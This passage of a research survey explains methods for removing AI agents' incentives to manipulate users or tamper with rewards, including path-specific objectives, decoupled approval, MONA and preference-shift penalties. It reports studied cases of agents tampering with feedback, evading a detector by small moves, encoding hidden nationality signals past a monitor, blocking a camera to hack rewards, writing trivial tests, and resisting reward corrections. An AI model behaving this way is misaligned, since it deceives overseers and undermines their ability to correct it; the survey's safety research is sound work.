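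Several earlier proposals are versions of these methods. Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual agent used a policy baseline, with the process of learning the reward as the delicate state. Krueger and colleagues' practice of moving recommenders between audiences is a restricted policy baseline. It only weakens the incentive, because each recommender eventually returns to an audience it has already influenced. Frozen reward models and decoupled approval, two training methods that the next section explains, are also versions of these methods.

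### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is too slow and brings a reward of only 1. The short path brings 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which brings no reward in itself but clears the short path.

The person's position is the delicate state, and the designers use a fixed-state prediction. While the person is on the path, the designers score actions as if the person will stay there whatever the agent does. Pushing the person and then trying the short path therefore scores 0. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

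If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent recalculates from their new position and takes the short path for 10. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with an agent that acted at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes pushed the person by accident.

| Agent | What it does | Average reward | Average reward if pushing costs 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Pushes the person and takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
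| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with some random actions | Usually takes the long path, but takes the short one after an accidental push | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The last column represents what the designers care about, and neither kind of agent received this score. In such a simple case, the designers could just add the penalty for pushing, but the method is meant for delicate states where nobody knows how to write such a penalty. The ordinary reward doesn't account for what happens to the person, so the path-specific agent's low ordinary reward is not a fault.

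The example may also have a weakness. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the calculation gives a score of 1 both to taking the long path at once and to pushing the person first and then taking it. An agent that happened to choose the push would then recalculate, find the short path clear and collect 10. Even a slight discount on later rewards makes taking the long path at once score higher, but then the agent avoids pushing the person only because pushing wastes a step.

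### Less drift in a simulated recommender

The next test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, in which population-based training rewarded networks for making their audiences more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues ran 20 networks on 10 types of user and 10 types of article for 2,000 steps, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. They treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender shouldn't try to change what people like but may win their loyalty through good service.

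Farquhar and colleagues applied the path-specific objective to the score that determined which networks to copy. With the fixed state, they calculated this score as though users still had their original tastes. For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's liking for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. For the policy baseline, they simulated how tastes would have developed if users had received random articles.

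All three versions slowed the change in tastes, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None of them meaningfully reduced accuracy or had much effect on loyalty, which Farquhar and colleagues had not tried to protect. The extra calculations added less than 15% to training time. Moving networks between audiences, as Krueger and colleagues had done, also reduced the change in tastes at first, because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and tastes changed more.

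Users' tastes still drifted under the path-specific objective. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. Accurate recommendations change tastes faster because they keep repeating each user's favourite topics. The path-specific objective removes the reward for changing tastes, but not the changes that accurate recommendations cause.

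The test can't show whether users ended up with better tastes, because Farquhar and colleagues did not claim to know what users should like and so had no measure of it. They also had to decide what to protect, which they acknowledge is an ethical choice. That choice is difficult for loyalty, for example, because an objective that treats loyalty as robust can reward dependence as well as good service.

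### Why experiments can't usually supply the score

Farquhar and colleagues could calculate these scores because they knew the rules of the simulation. With real users, developers would have to draw the causal diagram themselves and measure things that are hard to observe, such as beliefs. Even then, experiments alone would generally not determine the score for an agent that affects the world over more than one step.

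The score is hard to estimate because it combines what happens after one action with what would have happened after another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) discusses a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave another 552 a booklet of tips. To measure how much the workshops improved mental health other than by helping people find work, researchers would need to know how each person would feel after attending a workshop if they had only the job they would have found with the booklet. Nobody can be in both groups, so the data never contain this combination.

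Researchers can sometimes get round the problem with an assumption. In the notation used above, they assume that a person's outcome after action $a$ with the delicate state set to $z$ is statistically independent of the value the delicate state would have taken after $\bar a$. They can then combine the results of separate experiments:

$$P(Y_{a,Z_{\bar a}} = y) = \sum_z P(y \mid a, z)\, P(z \mid \bar a),$$

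where $Y$ is the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt point out that no study can check this assumption, because doing so would require seeing the same person in both situations.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, found a precise test for when experiments can't determine a path-specific effect, even in a model with no hidden common causes. Experiments can't determine the effect if the action affects a variable $W$ that then affects the outcome both along a path the researchers want to count and along one they want to leave out.

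Their example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches. In the model, headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so experiments can show how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as though they had never taken AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics. The answer would depend on how a patient would fare with the pneumonia that comes with AZT and the antibiotics they would have taken without it.

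A recommender that acts over several steps has the same problem. Suppose half its users return next week after action $a$, and half return after the default action. Returning users become interested in a topic, and each user who is both present and interested clicks once. Returning therefore affects clicks both directly and through the user's interests, and the score should include only the direct effect. The score for $a$ is the share of users who would return after $a$ and would also have become interested after the default action.

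Suppose a randomised trial finds that half the users return in each group. The share of users who would return in both cases is a half if the same people return, zero if different people do, and a quarter under the independence assumption. The trial's result would be the same in all three situations. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects of this kind as generally impossible to estimate without stronger assumptions.

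Simulation avoids the problem because developers can put the same simulated user through both actions with the same chance events. The result can be no more accurate than the simulation, but a wrong prediction doesn't restore the control incentive as long as the agent's action can't affect the prediction. If a recommender wrongly predicted that a user would lose interest in football, it would show them too little football, but it still wouldn't gain by changing their interests.

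### An earlier formula and its blind spots

Farquhar and colleagues' method generalises one from Jessica Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). Taylor credits the idea to Chris Olah and says that she helped to formalise it. Let $B$ be the part of the world whose influence the agent should ignore, such as the program that computes its reward, and let $C$ be the outcome. Taylor's formula is

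$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}[U(C)],$$

with

$$A \sim d,\quad A' \sim d',\quad B \sim P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(A)),\quad C \sim P(C \mid \mathrm{do}(A'), \mathrm{do}(B)).$$

The formula uses two separate draws of the agent's action. The first, $A$, comes from the agent's actual pattern of behaviour, $d$, which in effect serves as the default policy. $A$ determines only $B$. The second, $A'$, comes from an alternative pattern, $d'$, and determines the outcome together with $B$. The agent's behaviour is optimal if no alternative would score higher than $d$.

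A comment on Taylor's post shows how far the score can differ from what the agent achieves. An agent chooses 0 or 1, and an opponent sees the choice and copies it. The agent earns 1 only if the numbers differ, so it always earns 0. If Taylor's formula ignores the agent's influence on the opponent, the agent should choose each number half the time, and its calculated score is 0.5.

A fixed default wouldn't solve this. If the default were always to choose 0, the agent would choose 1, calculate a score of 1 and still earn nothing. A recommender could make the same mistake if its designers treat boredom as one of the user's delicate preferences, because the calculation wouldn't count the clicks it loses by repeating a topic.

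Another comment describes an agent that ignores useful evidence. The agent sees the result of a coin toss and then makes a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, somebody presses a button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it isn't, and the agent earns nothing otherwise. Making paperclips after heads and staples after tails would earn it 2.5 on average. Under Taylor's formula, it always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average, because the calculation makes the button press independent of the toss the agent saw. Farquhar and colleagues' policy baseline should handle this case better, since it predicts the delicate state from the present state of the world, including the coin. A fixed-state prediction would still leave out the coin.

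### When useful effects pass through the delicate state

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies path-specific objectives to two small games. In the first, a signaller, who is strong 90% of the time, chooses to defend or retreat. A second player sees this choice, but not the signaller's strength, and attacks if the signaller retreats. The signaller gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

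An ordinary agent always defends, which misleads the other player whenever the agent is weak. It earns 2.9 on average, compared with 2.8 for honest play. Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the agent's choice to the other player's decision, so that the agent could gain only by doing what suited its strength. It then learned to play honestly.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number and sends a message to another player, who bets on what the number is. The signaller earns points only through the other player's bet. With that influence removed, every message got the same score and the agent learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues compared this with "shielding", which checks each new policy for deception during training and rejects any that fail. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. But it needs a safe policy to start from, and the check examines every possible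 situation, which may not be practical in larger problems.

The second game illustrates a serious risk of using path-specific objectives in a chat assistant. An assistant that explains the flaw in a business plan helps by changing what the user believes. If developers treated all the user's beliefs as delicate, they would remove the reward for a good explanation along with the reward for flattery.

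There appear to be no direct applications of path-specific objectives from 2025 or 2026, although newer work has related aims. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach and treats changes in people's preferences as something for designers to control. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) is more similar, but it concerns a system that makes predictions and whose training must be "consequence-invariant". As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, such a system may predict the effects of an action, but it scores no better in training if it causes those effects. The requirement applies to the training rather than to the predictor, which will almost certainly make lopsided errors at first.

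*MONA* is the nearest successor to path-specific objectives for agents that act, and Sebastian Farquhar led the work on both. MONA rewards an agent for its immediate results and for how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. This removes the incentive to control any later state, so designers don't have to decide which parts of the world are delicate. But the agent may miss good plans that the overseer doesn't understand, and it can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action. MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn its reward immediately.

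## Training arrangements that stop influence from paying off

Path-specific objectives depend on a prediction of how the delicate state would have developed without the agent's influence, and nobody can fully check that prediction for real users. Developers can avoid this problem by changing how feedback reaches the agent, for example by counting fewer future rewards or collecting ratings of actions the agent didn't take. This doesn't require a causal model of the user, but each method works only if there is something else the agent can't influence.

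### When a shorter horizon helps and when it hurts

The simplest change is to shorten the horizon, so that the agent gains nothing from rewards that arrive later. Researchers have disagreed about whether this prevents unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a shorter horizon:

- It limits the kinds of influence an agent can learn. If changing someone's mind takes ten conversations, an agent trained on five at a time can't carry out the whole plan.
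- It can make influence not worth the cost. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, for example, paid off only over more than two steps. The theorem about long horizons generalises this.
- It can hide harm that appears later, so that the agent exerts influence it would otherwise have avoided.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the last effect with clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. Suppose that when a user trusts the site, clickbait brings a reward of 3 and an ordinary article brings 2. Seeing clickbait makes the user stop trusting the site, after which clickbait brings only 1, and an ordinary article brings 0 but restores the user's trust.

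A recommender with a one-step horizon always shows clickbait, because clickbait earns 3 rather than 2 at first, and 1 rather than 0 after that. Over ten steps it earns 3 + 9 = 12, while ordinary articles would have earned 20. With a two-step horizon, starting with an ordinary article can earn 2 + 3 = 5, while starting with clickbait earns at most 3 + 1 = 4. A recommender that makes a new two-step plan before each choice therefore shows ordinary articles every time. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

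The longer horizon helps here because the harm eventually reduces the recommender's clicks. It would not help Bob, who clicks more after he has changed. Developers therefore need to know which kind of influence they face before choosing a horizon. A short horizon also removes the reward for slow influence that people want, such as teaching someone a difficult subject.

An agent may also turn out to be less short-sighted than its developers intended. Krueger and colleagues found this when population-based training exposed a hidden incentive in their simulated recommenders.

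### Moving agents between copies of the environment

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this hidden incentive with "context swapping". They train several agents in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every agent to a different copy after each step. If an agent makes a sacrifice to improve its surroundings, the next agent in that copy gets the benefit.

A simple game from Krueger and colleagues shows why swapping can work. Cooperating lowers an agent's current reward by 0.5 but raises the next reward by 1. Without swapping, steady cooperation earns 0 a step, more than steady defection, so selection over several steps favours it. With swapping, a single defector among cooperators earns 0.5 a step, because it keeps arriving where another agent has just cooperated, while the cooperator that takes its previous place earns −1. Selection then favours defection, the short-sighted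 behaviour the researchers wanted.

Swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without population-based training. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also worked with Q-learning. Ten of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time without swapping, and none did with it.

In the simulated news recommender, swapping had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under population-based training. It mainly slowed learning in networks that did not use population-based training. In the earlier game, every copy rewarded the same move, so an agent lost nothing by switching copies. The recommenders' audiences started out identical, but each changed in response to what it saw, and the best recommendation for one could be wrong for another. Krueger and colleagues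 concluded that the method was unsuited to this setting. A real platform would probably have the same problem, since its groups of users differ from the start.

### Rating an action the agent did not take

Even with a short horizon or context swapping, an agent can still gain by interfering with the feedback on its current action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. The supervisor takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent can learn with a horizon of one step.

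Suppose an office assistant can either tidy files or change a setting that adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action that rating is for. The supervisor would rate tidying at 1 and changing the setting at 0. The assistant currently does each half the time.

| Action rated | Average rating if the assistant also takes that action | Average rating if it chooses its action separately |
|---|---|---|
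| Tidy the files | 1 | 6 |
| Change the setting | 10 | 5 |

With ordinary feedback, changing the setting looks far better than tidying. With decoupled approval, the changed setting raises the ratings of both actions equally often, so tidying rates higher by 1, which is the supervisor's true preference.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for a standard training method called policy gradients. Let $k$ be the action the supervisor rates in state $s$, $\delta(s,k)$ the true approval and $c_{s'}$ the amount that tampering adds in the state that follows. The average update is proportional to

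$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the agent's policy, $\pi_\theta$, and the gradient term is the direction of adjustment that makes $k$ more likely. Because the agent chooses $k$ independently of the action it takes, the part of the update due to tampering is $\mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]$ times the average gradient. That average is zero, since making some actions more likely must make others less likely. Only the true approval affects the average update.

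They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its feedback by moving a block. The table compares ordinary reinforcement learning with the policy-gradient versions of the approval methods.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
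| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% is probably how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The penalty failed because the agent trained with it learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time.

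Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions, with a horizon of one step, didn't go looking for the blocks but moved them when they came across them. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. It might matter more for a chat assistant, which is always close to the source of its feedback because every reply goes to the person who rates it.

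But chat also tends to break the proof's assumption that tampering affects the ratings of all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this often won't hold, because some actions are "self-aggrandizing" and raise only their own ratings. If a flattering reply persuades a user that flattery is helpful, that user will rate another flattering reply more highly too, so separating the two actions does not remove the advantage.

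The method also needs a lot of good feedback. In the experiment, the approval came from a network that had already learned the task from rewards agents could not alter, and training took roughly 100 million steps. A human supervisor would have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen.

### Scoring the future with the present reward function

An agent can sometimes alter the rule that turns events into rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this reward-function tampering. It includes editing the program that calculates the reward and interfering when people try to correct that program.

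Their example is a small grid where an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward program initially rewards rocks by mistake, and the user corrects it if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both rewards to 1 and pushing both rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

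Let $S_t$ be the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward settings at that time. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time $k$ maximises the first total below. Under "current reward-function optimisation", it maximises the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

In the second total, the agent scores every future state using the settings in place when it chooses a plan. Changing the settings to make both diamonds and rocks valuable therefore adds nothing to that plan's score.

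The agent may still have a reason to protect its present settings. If those settings reward rocks and it expects a correction to make it collect diamonds later, it does best by avoiding the user. Everitt and colleagues show that designers can remove this reason by having the agent plan as if it will keep following its present settings, even though it will follow any new ones. In the grid, this agent doesn't avoid the user or step on the tiles, and it collects diamonds after accepting the correction.

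An agent that takes future changes to its reward function into account will protect the function from accidental changes, but it will also resist legitimate corrections. An agent that ignores future changes will do neither, so designers have to decide whether they need protection from accidents or openness to correction more.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward settings have no other use to the agent. If other agents could read the settings, for example, an agent might change its own settings to convince them that it would cooperate. The states that the reward function scores must also exclude the settings, or the agent could gain by changing the settings even when its current ones did the scoring.

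### Freezing a model of what the user prefers

Developers can apply the same idea to a user's preferences. They collect people's judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and keep that model fixed while they train the agent. If the agent persuades a user to accept worse answers, the user's new opinion does not affect the score.

The agent can still gain from actions that change the user's preferences as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek longs to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy, and will hate it if he becomes one. A frozen model of his original preferences gives a high score for turning him into a poet and keeping him one, although each further step as a poet is worth −10 by his new preferences. The model rewards the life that changes his preferences, though it gives no reward for the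 change itself.

A frozen model can also reflect preferences that people have outgrown. Updating it with new judgments may not help, because the agent may have already influenced the users who provide them.

### MONA replaces later results with an overseer's judgment

A chat assistant or software agent with a very short horizon might never learn to do useful work that takes many steps. *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this by adding an overseer's view of the longer term to the reward. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximises

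$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. If the overseer expects clickbait to drive users away, its approval score can be low enough to outweigh the extra clicks.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses one action to set up an undeserved reward for a later one. The paper tests the method in three tasks, two of them with the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

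In a programming task, the model first writes tests and then writes code that should pass them. The first reward depends on whether the tests are correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. The second depends mainly on how many tests the code passes. Suppose a thorough set of tests and a trivial set are equally correct, and each earns 1. If the code passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones, ordinary training gives totals of 1.5 and 2, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA gives each set of tests 1 and doesn't count the later reward for code, so trivial tests have no advantage. In the experiment, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards, but the MONA models wrote code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

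In a loan task, the model rewrites an application without the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to approve it from the rewritten version alone. The researchers made nationality predict the correct answer perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to pass on the nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. A monitor checking the rewritten applications for references to nationality almost never detected any. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference to the model's decisions, and its score was about the best possible without that information.

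In the third task, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a grid should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in. The MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, so poor oversight made the safest setting less useful.

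### What the overseer must not see

MONA works only if the overseer bases approval on expected outcomes rather than actual ones. In a further loan experiment, the researchers instead based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the rewritten application. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, because this led the frozen copy to make better-scoring decisions.

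Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer asked a prediction market how well each rewritten application would score, traders might notice the hidden signal and predict a high score. The overseer would then reward the signal without knowing it was there. The safest overseers approve an action only if they can see for themselves why it would help.

Such an overseer would miss some good actions. *MONA* gives the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that baffled experts until it turned out to be brilliant. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take only one action, such as writing code in the programming task that stores the expected answer to each test. Developers must therefore divide the work into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

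*MONA* advised against using its method on the models available in January 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. The case for the method looks stronger now. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that more capable models exploit rewards in more sophisticated ways, including coordinated cyberattacks, and that training reinforces successful cheating. Evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

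Little follow-up work on MONA has appeared, and there seems to be no published test of it on language models from 2026. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the original grid environment. In the original data, the ordinary agent hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one trained on examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million, so it may not have learned enough either to do the task or to hack the reward.

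Research on training language agents often relies on the later results that MONA leaves out. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that agents on long tasks often receive rewards based only on the outcome, so the rewards don't show which decisions deserve credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) tries to solve this by working out afterward how much each step contributed. This could help an agent learn long tasks faster, but could also credit the step that set up a hack.

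### What each method assumes the agent cannot influence

| Method | What must be beyond the agent's influence | How a recommender or chat assistant might influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter horizon | The reward for its present action | A flattering reply earns a thumbs-up at once |
| Context swapping | The other copies of the environment | Users in one group share what they have seen with another |
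| Decoupled approval | How ratings of different actions compare | A persuasive reply makes users rate similar replies more highly |
| Present reward function | The settings in force when it chooses | Its earlier actions affected how developers set them |
| Frozen preference model | The judgments used to build the model | An earlier version influenced the users who gave them |
| MONA | The overseer's opinion of its present action | It gives a misleading explanation of why the action will help |

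Developers can enforce some of these conditions with ordinary engineering. They can restrict access to the reward program, or build a preference model from judgments collected before the agent existed. But they can't separate a user's opinion of a reply from the effect of reading it. For a chat assistant, they could instead have trained reviewers rate the replies. These reviewers have time to check the facts, and the assistant isn't praising their own plans. They can still make mistakes, and an assistant trained on their ratings would gain by exploiting those mistakes.

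## What an agent without the incentive can still change

Even if one of these methods works perfectly and a recommender gains nothing by changing its users' opinions, it still has to show them something, and what they see may change their opinions. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an "impact incentive" to cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive over a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the agent gains from the move.

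In a causal influence diagram, a control incentive over users' opinions requires a path from the agent's action through those opinions to the score. An impact incentive requires only that the action affect both the opinions and the score, by any route. A path-specific objective cuts the link from opinions to score, but the recommender's posts still affect both. To rule out an impact incentive from the diagram alone, designers would have to stop the posts from affecting either users' opinions or the score. They can rarely keep posts from affecting opinions, and if posts didn't affect the score, the recommender would have no reason to choose good ones.

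### Stability and the puzzle box

Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only when the delicate state is also stable, meaning hard to harm by accident. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if a person fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. An agent with no reason to look for the right spots will probably never open it.

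The paper also compares two ways of protecting a software project from deletion. If people have to type a command naming the project, hardly anyone will delete it by accident, but anyone who wants to delete it still can. A secret password would guard against both accidental and deliberate deletion. Path-specific objectives are most useful for things that are protected only against accidents.

It is hard to prove that something is stable, though a single harmful accident can show that it isn't. If deliberate action can harm a delicate state, an agent might take the same actions for an unrelated reason. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is a matter of degree, which designers have to judge from evidence. They think stability is a reasonable assumption for things that designers can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for things that already withstand competing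 pressures. Political beliefs might qualify, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. But their stability has limits, because in the experiment on X described earlier, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted some users' views on policy and current events.

### When attractive content also changes people

The comparison with random fumbling may also be too generous. A trained agent repeats whatever scores best, so its side effects can all push in the same direction. Suppose a user with her current opinions would click on an extreme video 50% of the time and a moderate one 40% of the time. A path-specific recommender that assumes her opinions will stay the same shows her the extreme video repeatedly, as it would if the video had no effect on her. But if each viewing makes her slightly more extreme, she may end up as radical as if the recommender had been trying to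 radicalise her. Farquhar and colleagues mention a similar case and call for more research on what they call "incentivized side-effects".

Removing the incentive still prevents some harm. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) criticises an early design of this kind, and a comment on the post gives an example of what the design can achieve. A website suggests five posts in a row, and the user leaves as soon as one doesn't appeal. The user follows a link to a cat post 50% of the time and a link to a first panda post 40% of the time, but after reading one panda post, follows every later panda link. Five cat posts bring an average of 0.97 clicks, while five panda posts bring 2. A recommender that ignores the change in the user's interests predicts only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, so it chooses cats. It doesn't give up clicks now to create an interest that would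 bring more clicks later.

Armstrong and Gorman object that an agent may still steer the protected variable as if that were its aim. In their example, an algorithm chooses a new player's first opponent in a mobile game, and its objective is to get the player to buy expensive equipment. A player who loses to someone with a flashy weapon may decide that the weapon was the reason they lost and buy one. To remove the incentive to distort players' rankings of weapons, the designers score each opponent by what the player would buy if they still had their original ranking.

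This works if the algorithm is choosing between an opponent with an ordinary longsword and one with a flashy sword that is no better. Both opponents teach the player that swords are useful, but only the one with the flashy sword changes the player's ranking. With the original ranking, the player would buy the cheaper sword in either case, so the algorithm gains nothing by choosing the flashy opponent.

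Another version of the example replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace, which is also no better than the longsword but requires different skills. A player who loses to the mace learns how to use one and also comes to overrate it. The longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 20.

| Situation | Skill learned | Ranking | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has the longsword | Sword | Both equal | 5 |
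| Opponent has the mace | Mace | Mace is better | 20 |
| Opponent has the mace, but the ranking doesn't change | Mace | Both equal | Unknown |

The score depends on the last row, which never appears in the algorithm's data. Let $K$ be 1 if the player has learned to use a mace and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be 1 if the player ranks the mace higher and 0 otherwise. The formula

$$5 + 15\,[\lambda R + (1-\lambda)K]$$

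fits the first two rows for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In the last row, it predicts spending of $20 - 15\lambda$. The mace loses its whole advantage only if $\lambda$ is exactly 1, meaning that the algorithm attributes all the extra spending to the ranking. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the algorithm expects the player to spend 12.5 and still chooses the opponent with the mace. It is using skill as a stand-in for the ranking, and the player ends up misled in the way the designers tried to prevent.

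With enough players, the data might include a few who learned to use the mace without overrating it. Armstrong and Gorman warn that these players may be very unusual. For example, one might be an artist who buys the mace for its looks and hardly notices how powerful weapons are. The algorithm would then choose everybody's opponents based on what the artist did.

One of the researchers behind the original design agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable is correlated with the score. The researchers had begun using the term "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable.

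The objection is strongest when an agent learns from records of real users. In a simulation, designers can create the missing situation by changing the player's skill and leaving the ranking alone. They could also protect both skill and ranking, so that the algorithm gained nothing by influencing either. But as the same commenter points out, each added protection leaves the algorithm less able to choose well. If designers protected everything the opponent could affect, the algorithm would do no better than picking opponents at random.

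### Penalising the change itself

Designers who worry about side effects can instead penalise the agent for causing them. As the sushi and vase examples showed, the choice of baseline matters, but so does the way the penalty measures change. Krakovna's 2018 article *AI Safety* explains a measure called relative reachability, which counts only the options that the agent has removed. For every state $x$ that the world could be in, it compares how easily the agent could reach $x$ from the present state, $s$, and from the baseline state, $s'$:

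$$d(s; s') = \sum_x \max\big(0,\; \rho(s', x) - \rho(s, x)\big).$$

In the simplest version, $\rho$ is 1 if the agent can get from the first state to the second and 0 if it can't. The agent is penalized for breaking a vase, because every state with an intact vase becomes unreachable. It isn't penalized for saving a vase that would otherwise have broken, since it could still break the vase later, so it has no reason to put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

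The relative reachability penalty increases with each further loss of reachable states, whereas a penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the starting state stops working after the first irreversible action. Krakovna describes a test in which an agent had to push a box out of its way. Whichever direction it pushed, it could not return both itself and the box to where they started. The simpler penalty therefore gave the agent no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where the box would be permanently stuck. With relative reachability, the agent took a longer route that left the box movable.

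Krakovna acknowledges that realistic environments have too many states for this calculation, and that people may care about changes that leave every state reachable. For example, if a recommender could draw a user into political extremism and later draw them out again, relative reachability might measure no loss.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a measure designed for preferences. They train a model on past records to infer users' preferences from their choices, then use it to simulate how those preferences would change under a new recommender. They compare the simulated changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designers trust. Their main candidate for safe shifts is "natural preference shifts", the way preferences would develop if users saw random items.

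Let the vector $x_t$ describe the item a user chooses at step $t$. Let $u_t$ describe the preferences the user has developed under the recommender, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the user would have after a safe shift. The value of the item to the user is the product $x_t^\top u_t$. The distance between the two sets of preferences is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t - x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

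which is how much more the user values the chosen items than they would have after a safe shift.

For example, suppose a user comes to value a feed full of football at 7 a day but would have valued it at 5 with natural tastes. A mixed feed is worth 6 either way. If the designers subtract $\beta D$ from engagement, the football feed scores $7 - 2\beta$ a day and the mixed feed scores 6, so the mixed feed scores higher when $\beta$ is above 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, the score is what the feed would be worth to someone with natural tastes. The penalty is then a kind of path-specific objective, and the recommender gains nothing by changing the user. Above 1, it would gain by making the user enjoy the feed less than they naturally would.

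Carroll and colleagues tested their approach on simulated users. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. When users were shown random items, their tastes stayed more varied and drifted the other way. By the study's own measure, the long-term recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty. The penalised recommender's result is unsurprising, because the measure was close to the one it was trained on. The more useful result is that the learned model predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a method that knew the simulation's true rules. But Carroll and colleagues had to assume that they knew how preferences lead to choices, and the predictions can't be checked in the same way for real users, because the true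 rules aren't known.

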